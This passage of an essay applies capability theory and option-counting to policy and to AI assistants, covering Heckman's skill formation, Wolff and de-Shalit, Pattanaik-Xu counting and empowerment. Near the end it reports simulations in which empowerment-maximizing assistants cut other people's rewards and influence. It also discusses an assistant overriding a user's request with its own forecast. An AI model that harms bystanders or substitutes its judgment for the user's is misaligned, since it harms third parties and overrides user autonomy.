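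Early help may also achieve little unless somebody follows it up. In a version of the model with two stages, Cunha and Heckman let adult skill depend on [γI₁^φ + (1 − γ)I₂^φ]^(1/φ), where γ is the weight of the early stage. The number φ, which is at most 1, measures how easily investment at one stage can replace investment at the other. If parents can borrow freely at an interest rate r between the stages, the best ratio of early to late investment is

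I₁/I₂ = [γ / ((1 − γ)(1 + r))]^(1/(1 − φ)).

With invented values of γ = 0.6 and r = 0.25, the expression in square brackets is 1.2. If φ is 0.5, parents should invest 1.2² = 1.44 times as much early as late. If φ is −1, the ratio is √1.2, or about 1.10. As φ falls further, the best split approaches even, and investment at only one stage is wasted. Cunha and Heckman use this to explain why minority children in Head Start, an American preschool programme, lost ground after they left and returned to disadvantaged surroundings.

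In estimates from data that follow American children over several years, children with more non-cognitive skill retain and build more cognitive skill, and cognitive skill helps non-cognitive skill in the same way. Parents' investment raises cognitive skills most in the early years and non-cognitive skills most later. Late investment also makes up for a lack of early investment better in non-cognitive skills than in cognitive ones. If this is right, a council that wants to help a struggling fifteen-year-old should probably work on her motivation and self-control before her test scores.

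Some support comes from the Perry Preschool Program, which randomly assigned disadvantaged American children to preschool. It did not raise their adult IQ, but participants later did better on achievement tests, were more often employed and committed fewer crimes. This fits the idea that non-cognitive skills produced these benefits, though the experiment did not vary those skills separately.

The estimates are less certain than the equations suggest. In *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, Cunha, Heckman and Schennach (2010) conclude that for most kinds of disadvantage it is best to invest more in early childhood than later. In other work, Cunha and Heckman find that for some disadvantages and some outcomes it is efficient to invest more in the later years. *Re-Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* corrects small coding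 errors in the 2010 study and relaxes some of its restrictions, which reverses some of its results. In *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation*, Agostinelli and Wiswall find that investment at ages five and six does substantially more for children with fewer skills, which is the opposite of what complementarity implies.

A programme in rural China provides a more direct test. Each week, home visitors spent an hour showing caregivers how to play with and teach their children, and recorded each child's progress. The children all joined at the same time in 2015, aged 6 to 25 months, and each lesson depended only on the child's age, so two children could reach the same lesson with very different amounts of earlier teaching. Heckman and colleagues found that earlier teaching sped up later learning among children of low and normal ability, and that low-ability children partly caught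 up. They found no such effect among high-ability children, who had usually mastered the material before each level began.

This is good evidence that early help makes later help more effective, at least over a few years and for the children who most need it. It is weaker evidence about fertility, because the main analysis follows each skill separately and the data were too limited to estimate fully how one skill contributes to another.

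Heckman and Corbin (2016), in *Capabilities and Skills*, apply this work to the capability approach. They equate skills with what Nussbaum calls internal capabilities, and criticize capability theorists for not explaining how people acquire them. This criticism is fair for much of the literature, but less so for Wolff and de-Shalit, who ask which disadvantages cause others. Still, they don't say at what age a remedy works best either.

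Heckman and Corbin also claim that fairness and efficiency do not conflict in early childhood, because helping the children who most need it also brings high returns. Later the two often conflict. They report that most job training and literacy programmes for less able adolescents and adults bring low returns, although mentoring combined with work does better. The cash payments in Baby's First Years suggest that not every kind of help produces skills, even in the early years. Heckman and Corbin use "investment" to mean above all mentoring, emotional support and teaching that adapts to the child.

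Their economics does not settle whether a forty-year-old who reads badly has a claim to help when a lesson for a toddler would yield more, and they acknowledge that it has no moral criteria of its own. To decide this, the council needs a view about what its help is for.

### A society in which disadvantages no longer cluster

Wolff and de-Shalit want governments to decluster disadvantage until nobody can say for sure who the worst-off people are, rather than aim for the largest total. They compare such a society to a decathlon in which no athlete is clearly the best all-rounder (p. 150).

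They rank people on each functioning against the rest of society. Suppose Dana is at the 3rd percentile for work, health and affiliation, and Eli is at the 40th for all three. Dana is worse off than Eli whatever weights anyone uses. If Dana were at the 3rd percentile for work but the 80th for affiliation, whether Dana was worse off would depend on how much affiliation matters, and people would disagree about that. Wolff told Berges that a society full of such disagreements is closer to equality than ours. A pluralist can recognize clusters of disadvantage like Dana's without the weights that the council's calculation needed.

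Rankings don't show how badly off people are in absolute terms, a weakness Wolff and de-Shalit discuss on pages 150 and 151. In one country the worst-fed people eat only seasonal vegetables, while the best-fed have any vegetable all year round. In another country the worst-fed are malnourished. The two countries' rankings could be identical. Clusters of disadvantage don't show how urgent a problem is either. Malnutrition would damage people's health and schooling, but a dull diet might also go with slightly worse health and schooling. Wolff and de-Shalit accept that a government must also record how people are doing in absolute terms. This should add little work, since it has to assess people before it can rank them.

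A government could also break up clusters by making life worse for people at the top. Wolff and de-Shalit consider this undesirable if nobody else gains, and want an audit in absolute terms to detect it (p. 152). They don't rule out all losses for the better off, and accept that many people who now do well in everything would find others overtaking them in some respects (p. 165). For example, if a school stops favouring the children of its former pupils, those children lose an advantage, but others get the places.

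A more awkward objection is that fertile help may only move one person past another. Suppose Dana rises from the 3rd percentile to the 12th in work, health and affiliation, overtaking a neighbour who was at the 10th in all three. The neighbour is now worse off than Dana in all three and replaces her in the cluster of disadvantage.

Wolff and de-Shalit reply that no policy is likely to raise someone equally in every respect, and that governments usually provide fertile functionings to everyone (p. 153). Removing a source of radiation, for example, helps the people who live beside it and also makes others less likely to become disadvantaged. They concede that if declustering were all that mattered, a government should avoid fertile functionings and instead give different groups different benefits that do not lead to others, so that the groups' rankings vary across functionings.

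They do not recommend this, because they also care about efficiency and about how well people are doing in absolute terms. But then their judgement rests mostly on those other aims. Dana is much better off, and the neighbour is no worse off than before unless Dana has taken something scarce, such as one of a fixed number of good jobs. It makes more sense to use clusters to find the people who most need help than to treat fewer clusters as the measure of success.

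Some clusters of advantage are worth keeping. Wolff and de-Shalit would not want to separate education from the fulfilment that is part of being educated, but they see nothing essential in the link between education and high pay. Many links fall between these two cases. For example, friends help protect a person's health by noticing when he is ill. This link is neither an arbitrary social arrangement nor part of what friendship means, and nobody should want to break it. A council can instead give people without friends some of the same protection by arranging regular visits.

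### Claims that do not depend on spillovers

A person can do very badly in one respect without this affecting the rest of her life. Wolff and de-Shalit point out that a search for clusters would miss her (p. 151). The council's calculation would also give her low priority, because helping her brings no spillovers. Yet Nussbaum's comfortable citizen who lacks religious freedom still has a serious claim.

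Wolff and de-Shalit deal with part of this problem by dividing the decisions between a government and its agencies (pp. 161–163). If two patients need the only available heart, doctors should choose between them on medical grounds, without asking who has fewer friends or less education. The government, which decides how much money the hospital gets and whether it performs transplants at all, should consider what would most help the people who are worst off overall. The fertility of a functioning therefore affects budgets but not the treatment of individual patients.

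This protects the patient only if the hospital has a transplant unit. A service for a rare condition that affects nothing else might never receive funding. The council could therefore set aside part of its budget for anyone who falls below a minimum in any one functioning, and compare spillovers only when it spends the rest. But some people need round-the-clock nursing for a very small improvement, so meeting the minimum could use up the whole budget.

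Wolff and de-Shalit accept that cost can override a sound claim, but only in extreme cases (p. 159). They also doubt many reports that nothing can be done. A social worker told them that standard treatments failed his young clients, who were addicted to hard drugs, because the treatments relied on talking and the clients, in constant crisis, couldn't talk. He said he had found several cheap methods that worked without talking, though this is his own account rather than the result of a trial. Still, the low returns of existing programmes show only what people have tried so far, which is why Wolff and de-Shalit count research into better methods as a way of giving priority to the worst off.

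### Four ways to help

The council now has to decide what kind of help to give. In *Disability Among Equals*, Wolff uses his division between internal resources, external resources and social structure to distinguish four kinds, which also appear in chapter 10 of *Disadvantage*. Personal enhancement changes the person, for example through education or surgery. Cash compensation gives her money to spend as she likes. Targeted resource enhancement gives her something for a particular use, such as a computer for a student with a learning disability, who may not sell it. Status enhancement changes laws, attitudes or buildings so that people can do more with what they already have.

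Take the widower who longs for company but cannot manage the stairs. A surgeon could replace his hip. The council could send him money, give him taxi vouchers for trips to the club, or install a lift.

Wolff sees a strong case for the operation. Physical and mental abilities are useful almost everywhere, and the benefit usually comes fairly soon, whereas changing a society can be slow and very expensive. But always helping by changing people implies that there is one right way to be. In Wolff's example, women can get good jobs only if they meet a standard of beauty. A graduate who needs work may sensibly want cosmetic surgery, and her refusal alone would change nothing. Yet each operation strengthens the standard for her younger sisters, so it would be better if employers stopped caring about beauty.

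Help such as a lift adds to capability security even for people who never use it. The widower's neighbour may be able to climb the stairs today, but she has less to fear from a broken hip if the building has a lift. Wolff and de-Shalit make the same point about clubs (p. 177). A married man who never goes to one is still more secure in a town full of clubs, because he would have somewhere to meet people if his wife died.

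Changes to the rules can also backfire. Wolff and de-Shalit mention a British law that gave tenants of unfurnished homes an automatic right to renew their leases, after which landlords stopped offering such homes (p. 169). Another law gave workers strong job protection after six months, and employers turned to very short contracts. Wolff and de-Shalit concede that stories like these are partly folklore. Even so, a council that wants to make tenants more secure should first ask how landlords will respond.

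Helping people with one functioning can also damage another. In the 1960s and 1970s British councils moved people from slums into tower blocks with better heating and sanitation, but many tenants lost their neighbours. In the council's invented units, suppose that rehousing adds 1 unit of health but costs each person half a unit of affiliation. If losing affiliation does as much harm as gaining it does good, the loss cancels 0.5 × 1.56 = 0.78 of the gain, leaving 0.22.

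Moving a whole street into one tower might not have prevented this, because neighbours meet on the way home from the shops, not in a high-speed lift. Wolff and de-Shalit would have considered repairing the old houses, with residents helping to plan the work and doing some of it for pay (pp. 178–179). This might have cost more per home, but it could have given people skills and more control over their surroundings.

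### Stigma

Wolff told Berges that help can go wrong in two ways. It may not fit the problem, as when a government sends money to someone who is lonely, or it may humiliate the person it helps, as a soup kitchen can by showing everyone that its customers are poor. Wolff's mother had an industrial injury and had to appear before a panel of doctors every year to keep her benefit. She undressed in an office, performed exercises and was told what percentage disabled she was. She passed each time but found it utterly humiliating.

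A kinder panel would have helped, but any benefit with conditions requires someone to check them. Wolff and de-Shalit add that it can hurt even to admit to yourself that you qualify (p. 171). This matters when choosing where to act because humiliation damages affiliation, which may be a fertile functioning.

Their example is a man who is awkward with strangers and has just lost his wife (pp. 176–177). The council could give free club membership to anyone who passes a test of loneliness, which fits his problem but requires him to register as lonely. Or it could subsidize clubs and evening classes for everyone, and then he could say he came to learn Spanish.

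The general subsidy will probably cost more. Suppose a town has 600 lonely residents (all figures are invented). Free membership costs 100 a person, and 150 of them are willing to take the test, so the council spends 15,000. A general subsidy costs 40 a person and attracts 2,000 members, of whom 400 are lonely, so the council spends 80,000. It spends 200 for each lonely person instead of 100, but reaches 400 of them instead of 150. Whether the subsidy is worth the extra money depends on the other uses of that money and on how much the other 1,600 members gain.

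Wolff and de-Shalit also suggest compromises, such as giving food vouchers to everyone but more of them to the poor, so that using one at the till doesn't show that a person is poor (p. 160). They prefer designs like this to telling people not to feel ashamed.

### Supporting without imposing

Even if affiliation spreads benefits, a council could not guarantee it by force, as it could with some functionings, such as being fed. If the widower had to attend the club to keep his pension, he might have company, but he would be unlikely to feel that he belonged.

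Wolff and de-Shalit think the limits on government concern how it acts, not which parts of life it touches (p. 175). They therefore disagree with liberals who conclude that government should stay out of loneliness because it is a private matter. Few people object to public advice about sexual health, although sex is very private. A government can also subsidize a club without making anyone attend.

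The line is harder to draw when help changes what people want. Heckman and Corbin point out that traits such as patience are both skills and preferences, so a programme that teaches self-control also changes what a child will choose later. They ask what principle a society should use to judge policies that shape the preferences people would judge them by, but they offer no answer. Nussbaum's exception for children helps a little, since an adult who learned to wait as a child can still decide to spend all her money at once, whereas one who never learned may find it hard to save.

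Leah's case raises the same question about an adult. Wolff and de-Shalit would like the government to weaken the customs that made her choose between an education and her family's support (pp. 179–180). They concede this might come too late for her. In the meantime they suggest payments for women who finish their education, affordable childcare, and advice centres that could replace the mystics.

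Leah's parents might call this imposing one way of life on another. Wolff and de-Shalit judge whether an opportunity is genuine by what a person would have to give up, and that is a fair test here. If Leah can turn down the payment and keep everything she had before, the government has added a choice. If it cuts her child benefit when she stays at home, it puts her in much the same position as her father did, because living as she thinks best would again mean giving up something she needs.

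## What counting options measures and what it misses

A payment that Leah is free to refuse adds an option to her life and takes none away. A government that wants to avoid imposing anything might go further and give everyone as many options as it can, without asking which ones are worth having. Its target would then be an option count, which measures a person's freedom by the number of alternatives open to them. A generative target, by contrast, is a goal, such as affiliation, that a government chooses because it expects that reaching it will open up or improve other parts of people's lives. Engineers face the same choice between targets when they build AI agents to help people without knowing what those people want, and some have chosen a form of counting.

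### Three axioms

Two economists found a surprisingly short route to counting. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set out three axioms for comparing sets of options. Let A and B be such sets. Write A ≽ B if A offers at least as much freedom as B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same amount. The axioms are:

- **Indifference between no-choice situations:** {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. People with only one option are equally free, whatever the option is.
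- **Strict monotonicity:** {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Having two options offers more freedom than having just one of them.
- **Independence:** if x is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away from both, leaves their ranking unchanged.

The theorem is that any transitive ranking satisfying these axioms has A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many members as B.

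For example, someone who can only get to work by bus and someone who can only cycle are equally free by the first axiom. If a railway station opens near both of them, they are still equally free by independence, so {bus, train} ~ {bicycle, train}. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes the amount of freedom. Since enough swaps can turn any set into any other set of the same size, all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

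Adding an option also always increases freedom. Strict monotonicity gives {bus, train} ≻ {bus}, and if both people now get a car, independence gives {bus, train, car} ≻ {bus, car}. We can repeat this step for larger sets. Any set of three ranks above some set of two, and all sets of two tie, so it ranks above every set of two. Pattanaik and Xu did not assume that every pair of sets could be compared, but this follows from their axioms. In their abstract, they called the result the "naive principle of simply counting".

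Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms one at a time to find out which was responsible for the counting result. If an extra option is only required not to reduce freedom, the one alternative to counting is a ranking on which all sets offer the same freedom. If we also keep only half of independence, so that adding a shared option preserves a ranking but removing one need not, we can also have rankings that count options up to some number, say five, and ignore any beyond that. All of these rankings still ignore what the options are. Foster concludes that the first axiom is responsible for the result. Without it, one could give each option a weight and add up the weights, much as the council did with its three programmes.

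### Dreadful options and good ones

Sen attacked the same axiom. Schokkaert's *The capabilities approach* recounts Sen's example of a woman who wants to walk home from her office. In one case she may walk but not hop on one leg, and in the other she may hop but not walk. She much prefers walking, so it is strange to say that she is equally free in both. Someone choosing among three options she finds dreadful also has the same option count as someone choosing among three she finds good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* contrasts the option of buying a tenth brand of washing powder with the option of voting. It also gives Sen's example of eradicating malaria from a region, which removes the "option" of living in a malarial area but makes the people there freer.

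Judging each set by its best member, as standard economics does with a shopper's budget, would be a simple repair, but a government could then abolish everything except the option each person would have chosen anyway without anyone counting as less free. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, gives two reasons to resist this. Choosing may itself be part of a good life, and the unchosen options can change what a person is doing. For example, someone who prefers *The Times* to other newspapers might stop reading it if the government banned the others, and a person with no food to refuse cannot fast.

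A ranking of option sets can use both quality and number. Suppose Jill likes x best, then y, then z. If quality comes first and number only breaks ties, {x} ranks above {y, z}. If number comes first, {y, z} ranks above {x}. A more cautious rule ranks one set above another only when the first does at least as well on both counts, so it leaves these two unranked. The axioms do not help to choose among these rules, and the choice depends on how much weight having alternatives deserves.

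Foster gives a better reason to value having several options, which is that Jill may not yet know what she wants. She has to choose a university before she knows whether she wants to be a teacher or a civil engineer, so a university that prepares her for both careers is valuable. The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed giving each possible preference a probability and averaging over them. Foster points out that if every ordering of the options is equally likely, Arrow's method can reduce to counting the options.

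Suppose we score Jill's favourite of five careers 5, her next favourite 4, and so on down to 1. We know nothing about her tastes, so any career is equally likely to get any score. If she takes the best career open to her, her expected score is 3 with one career open, 4 with two, 4.5 with three, 4.8 with four and 5 with all five. In general, with k of n careers open, the expected score is k(n + 1)/(k + 1). This always rises with k, so counting open careers ranks the sets correctly by expected score. But counting exaggerates the value of later options, since the second adds a whole point and the fifth only 0.2.

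So counting is the right method for someone who knows nothing about what people want. But a council usually knows something, such as that few people want to hop home, and it can ask the widower whether he would like company.

### Why measure freedom without ranking options

The political philosopher Ian Carter thinks Sen's objection confuses how good a person's options are with how much freedom she has. In his view, the woman who must hop home has a worse option than the woman who must walk, but not less freedom. Carter (2021) explains in *Grounding Equal Freedom* that liberals treat freedom as a standard separate from utility or well-being. They say that people should have equal freedom, or as much as possible. If we measured freedom by how good a person's options are, these would become demands about well-being, and it would be pointless to make them separately.

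Carter distinguishes the specific value of a freedom, such as the value of being free to practise a religion, from the non-specific value of having freedom as such. He can therefore accept that having the vote matters more than having a tenth washing powder to choose from, by saying that the vote has more specific value. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he measures how much freedom a person has by the extent of the physical changes she is able to make to her surroundings.

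Non-specific value needs a defence, because it is not obvious why anyone should care about the sheer amount of freedom. Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* collects several reasons from the liberal tradition. Officials may be wrong about which options are good, and everyone may learn from people who try ways of life that others think worthless. Living by one's own judgement may also be part of living well, even when that judgement is poor. A government that accepts these reasons will want to keep open some options that it does not rate highly.

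The philosopher Matthew Kramer answers the argument from error by saying that people's judgements about which freedoms matter are very often correct. Garnett thinks many liberals will therefore end up with a two-part measure, one part for the worth of particular freedoms and one for freedom in general. The weight of the second part depends on how much they worry about officials' mistakes. That seems right, so Carter's argument supports counting options as a check on value judgements rather than as a replacement for them.

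Even the second part may not be a count. Pattanaik and Xu themselves noted that a choice between a train and a blue car seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. If the point of extra options is to insure against having misjudged the blue car, the train does that better than the red car. Garnett imagines a state that allows only heterosexual marriage but offers licences in many fonts. The fonts multiply the options but barely change the range of lives people can lead. Similarly, few people would care whether a fridge held fifty identical cans of Coke or five hundred.

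Carter answers that his physical measure already approximates variety, because an option very like the existing ones adds little to the total extent of the changes a person can make. Garnett also defends counting as one component of a neutral measure. The economist Robert Sugden raised a further problem for both of them, which is that one must decide what makes two options different before counting them. Evening classes in Spanish and Italian would be two options to a person who wants to speak to her Italian grandmother, but might be one to a person who only wants to get out of the house. Someone has to judge which differences matter, so it is hard to count options without making the value judgements that counting was supposed to avoid.

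### Empowerment

Machine learning researchers have a version of counting, called empowerment, that avoids this problem in simple cases because their programs come with a list of possible states of the world. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005). Empowerment is the greatest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about its later state.

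Suppose an agent in state s can take a sequence of n actions, A, after which the world is in state S′. Its empowerment is

Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

and the maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could mix its actions. H(S′) is the entropy of the later state, a measure in bits of how uncertain it is. H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which actions the agent took. The difference is large if the agent could bring about many different states and its actions settle which one occurs.

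In a deterministic world, the actions determine the later state, so H(S′ | A) = 0 and only H(S′) is left. If the agent can reach N states, H(S′) is at most log₂ N. The agent attains this maximum by picking one action sequence for each state and choosing among them uniformly at random. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ N, which is 3 bits for eight reachable states and 0 for one.

On an open grid, an agent that can stay put or move one square in any of four directions can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. In a corridor one square wide it can reach 11, or 3.46 bits. Because the logarithm rises with the number of reachable squares, empowerment ranks these situations just as counting would. It also satisfies the axiom that Sen rejected, since an agent with one reachable state has zero empowerment however good or bad that state is.

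Unlike a simple count, empowerment falls when actions are unreliable. If a person has two buttons that each open a different door, and both always work, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button opens the wrong door one time in five, she has only about 0.28 bits, although both doors can still open.

### Helping people without knowing their goals

Most methods for building helpful agents first try to work out what the person wants. An agent that guesses wrong can do harm, for instance by steering her away from her destination. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020), by Yuqing Du, Stas Tiomkin and colleagues, proposed that the agent instead try to increase the person's empowerment. They tested this in simple grid worlds and then with people steering a simulated lunar lander. Computing empowerment exactly was too slow for the lander, so they used a rough substitute based on how much outcomes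 varied across different actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers, Evan Ellis and colleagues, extended the idea to larger problems, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

The following year the same group applied it to language models that help people write computer code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues observed that coding assistants often write too much and make choices that the programmer wanted to make. They used existing text to train an assistant to write the predictable part of what came next and stop when the text became hard to predict, since that is probably where the programmer has a decision to make. In a study, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and they accepted them at a 31 per cent higher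 rate. In a separate test with simulated programmers on difficult problems, it raised their success rate by an average of 192 per cent, to nearly three times the rate with a model trained to imitate text.

This is encouraging evidence that an assistant can be useful without first identifying a goal. But the study was small, and the programmers had already chosen to write code, so nearly all the options the assistant left open were relevant to something they wanted. The study doesn't show that maximizing someone's options is a good way to help her with the rest of her life. The method also treats unpredictable code as a sign that the programmer has a decision to make, but an unpredictable line may be unimportant.

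The experiments above have one person and one assistant. Claire Yang, Maya Cakmak and Max Kleiman-Weiner added other people in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025). They built simulated grid worlds shared by several people and trained assistants to maximize one person's empowerment. In some of these worlds, the assistant substantially reduced another person's rewards and influence over the environment. Training the assistant on everyone's empowerment together reduced the harm, but the person it was originally meant to help did less well.

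These are simulated people in very simple worlds, so the results don't show how often this would happen in a home or a hospital, but they do show that it can happen without any malice in the design. The problem is an old one in economics. Schokkaert describes an argument by the economist Kaushik Basu about two people who trade a fixed stock of goods. Each is formally free to buy anything within her budget, but what she can actually have depends on what the other keeps. Similarly, in the town with twenty good jobs, each new graduate's opportunity reduced an older graduate's.

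Adding up everyone's empowerment does not fully solve this. Suppose two neighbours can each reach 10 states, for a total of log₂ 10 + log₂ 10, or about 6.64 bits. If an assistant raises one of them to 50 states and cuts the other to 2, the total is log₂ 50 + log₂ 2, which is also about 6.64. An assistant that cared only about the total would be indifferent between the two outcomes. The logarithm does favour people with very few options, since going from one option to two adds a whole bit, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.014. A designer who wants to protect the second neighbour further has to add that concern. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham do so in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), with an objective that accounts for inequality and risk as well as the amount of power people have.

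### The case for a long horizon

A defender of counting can say that most of the objections so far concern options available now. People whose friendships lead to better work or health can do more later, so a count of the options a programme will have opened in ten years' time already includes fertility. Someone who makes friends this year may hear of a job next year and afford a better flat the year after. The council need not decide that affiliation is special, because a count that looks far enough ahead will show that it is.

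This is a good argument. It explains why an agent that maximizes its empowerment on a grid will fetch a key when its horizon is long enough for it to reach the door and go through. It also answers the malaria example, since people without malaria can do more over the following years. Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), found that empowerment correlated strongly with how well AI agents performed on tasks in language games and web browsing.

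In an invented example, programme A immediately adds 10 options to a person's life, perhaps by giving her a pass to ten leisure facilities. Programme B starts a community group, which adds 1 option now and 3 in each of the next four years, as members hear about work, share childcare and organize trips. A leads by 10 to 1 after one year, but the two are level in the fourth year and B leads by 13 to 10 after five. Someone who looked only at the first year would have wrongly chosen A.

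But community groups often close. If the group has a probability of 0.8 of surviving each year, B's expected total is

1 + 3 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴) ≈ 8.1,

and A wins again. For B to come out ahead over five years, the group would need a yearly chance of survival of about 0.89.

The defender can reply by looking further ahead. With the same chance of survival and 3 more options in every year the group lasts, B's expected total over eight years is about 10.5, again more than A's. The answer has now changed three times, depending on how many years we count and on one assumption about how long groups last.

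The result also depends on what one counts. The calculation assumes that options last once somebody has opened them. A job contact may well outlive the group, but shared childcare probably won't. If every option disappeared when the group closed, B would provide only 0.8⁴ × 13, or about 5.3, expected options in the fifth year. If having an option for four years matters more than having it for one, the council should add up the options available in each year. Even if the group is certain to survive, A then provides 50 over five years, and B provides 1 + 4 + 7 + 10 + 13 = 35. If the group keeps growing at the same rate, the totals are equal at seven years, and B is ahead only after that.

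### What still separates the two targets

A longer horizon makes counting more sensible, but the council still learns only how many options there will be. Suppose the woman in the example cannot swim, dislikes gyms and wants work that fits around her children. One of B's options is such a job, and none of A's ten matters to her. The leisure pass is worth less to her than the job over any horizon, although after a year the pass is ahead by 10 to 1. An AI agent that maximizes a person's empowerment has the same problem. If it can open either a door to a hundred empty rooms or a door to a single room with her medicine, it may open the wrong one. Counting could favor the medicine only if the horizon were long enough for her illness to restrict what she could do, and preserving her options is a poor reason to fetch it.

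The council could weight each option, but it would then have to decide which parts of life matter, and counting was meant to avoid that decision. A count weighted this way would differ little from a generative target.

An option count also doesn't record whether people use their options. The pass adds ten for someone who never leaves her flat. A club adds one for the widower who cannot manage the stairs, and Leah's college place counts too, unless the council counts only what Wolff and de-Shalit call genuine opportunities. Even genuine opportunities may have few later effects if nobody takes them. The argument for a long horizon depends on the assumption that a person with friends will hear of jobs, but she will hear of them only if she sees her friends.

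Empowerment has the same weakness, because its maximum covers every sequence of actions the person could take, including those she would never choose. An alternative is to measure the information in the actions she tends to take. But if the contented gardener does the same thing every morning, he scores zero, because his actions carry no information about the future beyond what anyone could have predicted. An assistant that tried to raise his score would have to disrupt a life he likes.

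Reliability also needs separate attention. The figure of 8.1 is an expected value, and nobody actually ends up with 8.1 options. With a survival rate of 0.8, a person has a 41 per cent chance of ending up with all 13 options, and a 20 per cent chance that the group closes within the year and leaves her with 1. The leisure pass gives her 10 for certain. As with Ana's and Ben's wages, a single expected value hides this difference. Empowerment has an advantage over a raw count because it automatically discounts unreliable actions, but it is also a single number. Foster mentions another difficulty, raised by the economist Walter Bossert, which is that Pattanaik and Xu's approach assumes people control their choices completely. If there is even a small chance of ending up with an option by accident, adding a terrible one may make a person worse off.

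The most serious practical difficulty is estimating distant effects. Researchers can compute empowerment on a small grid because they wrote its rules, though even there an agent with five possible actions has nearly ten million possible sequences of ten steps. Nobody has such rules for a community group. If B added 2 options a year instead of 3, its five-year total would be lower than the alternative's, 9 to 10, even if the group were certain to survive. A council could easily make an error of that size. Designers of an AI assistant would have an even harder task, because its effects on a user's friendships might take years to appear.

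Past options are also hard to measure, though Schokkaert reports some progress with surveys that ask people directly about their abilities and the constraints they face, including one with more than 60 indicators. These surveys cover particular parts of life rather than every option, so the researchers have already decided which parts are worth asking about.

Pursuing a generative target also requires long-run estimates, and the evidence that affiliation improves income or physical health is thin. But even if the community group never leads to a job, its members may have made friends, which most people want for its own sake, and the council can find out within a year whether they have. If the council had funded the group only for the 13 options it expected, and those never appeared, the programme would have failed by its own standard. That favours choosing a few functionings that are worth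 having in themselves and using their wider benefits to decide which to start with. The council can still count options to check whether a programme that succeeds on its own terms is leaving people with fewer alternatives than before.

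## Choosing what an AI assistant should promote

Companies that build general-purpose AI assistants also have to choose what the assistants should promote for users they will never meet. An assistant can do what the user asks, try to widen the user's options, or favour functionings that are likely to improve other parts of the user's life. These approaches lead to much the same response when someone wants a recipe, but to different responses when a person's problems make each other worse.

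Marek, an invented user, has troubles of that kind. He is 46 and lost his warehouse job eight months ago. He owes 6,000 on credit cards, and the repayments take 180 of his 900 monthly income. He stopped meeting his old colleagues because he could not afford to go out, and most weeks he speaks only to cashiers. One evening he asks an AI assistant to help him apply for warehouse jobs, and over the next hour he also mentions his debt and isolation.

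### Three answers to Marek

| Target | Work | Debt | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do as asked | Write the applications | Answer any questions he asks | Leave it alone |
| Widen his options | Add jobs in other trades and towns, and training courses | List every way to repay or borrow, including a new loan | List clubs, forums and apps |
| Favour generative functionings | Ask whether former colleagues know of openings | Suggest free debt advice before any more borrowing | Use the job search as a reason to get back in touch |

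The case for doing as asked is stronger than the table suggests. Marek knows things the assistant doesn't, such as his falling-out with those colleagues, and an assistant that sticks to the applications can't meddle. But he was tired and worried when he asked, and he may never have heard of the free debt adviser two streets away.

Widening his options works badly here. A new loan gives him more to choose from tomorrow but less in every month of repayments, so an assistant would have to look far ahead to count it as a loss. Each town and trade the assistant adds also lengthens the list of jobs, but a man worn down by eight months of rejections may just close the page. Ratti and Graves (2025) point out in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* that more capabilities don't always make a life better, giving the capability to become a hitman as an example.

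The generative answer depends on estimates. Suppose Marek has ten hours a week for his job search. An hour spent on one application has a 2 per cent chance of getting him a job, and an hour spent contacting a former colleague has a 5 per cent chance (invented figures). Ten applications give him a chance of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent a week. Five applications and five conversations give him 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 30 per cent. But if a conversation has only a 1 per cent chance, the mixed week gives him about 14 per cent, and the assistant has made his search worse by steering him away from what he asked for.

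The assistant doesn't know which figure is right for Marek. The LinkedIn experiments suggest that contacts help people find work, but they don't show how likely that is for one warehouse worker in one town. Still, the mixed week would give him five hours of conversation with people he used to like, which is worth something even if it doesn't lead to a job.

### What developers instruct

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is now based on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI takes supporting human agency to mean strengthening people's ability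 to understand, choose and act for themselves. This is closer to Nussbaum's internal capabilities than to a count of options, because a longer list of jobs wouldn't make Marek any better at choosing among them.

OpenAI also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). It wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to reflect, and to raise such points where appropriate. But the model may not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. So it could ask Marek about his old colleagues, but even if it expected him to change his mind, it couldn't draft messages to them instead of the applications.

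The previous year's version had more detail on relationships. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) added a section telling the assistant to support users' connections to the wider world. The assistant may not form any relationship that weakens a user's capacity or desire for human company. In one example, a user is thinking of dropping all his friends because they never understand him. OpenAI recommends that the assistant sympathize and ask whether he has told them how he feels, rather than encourage him to rely on the assistant instead.

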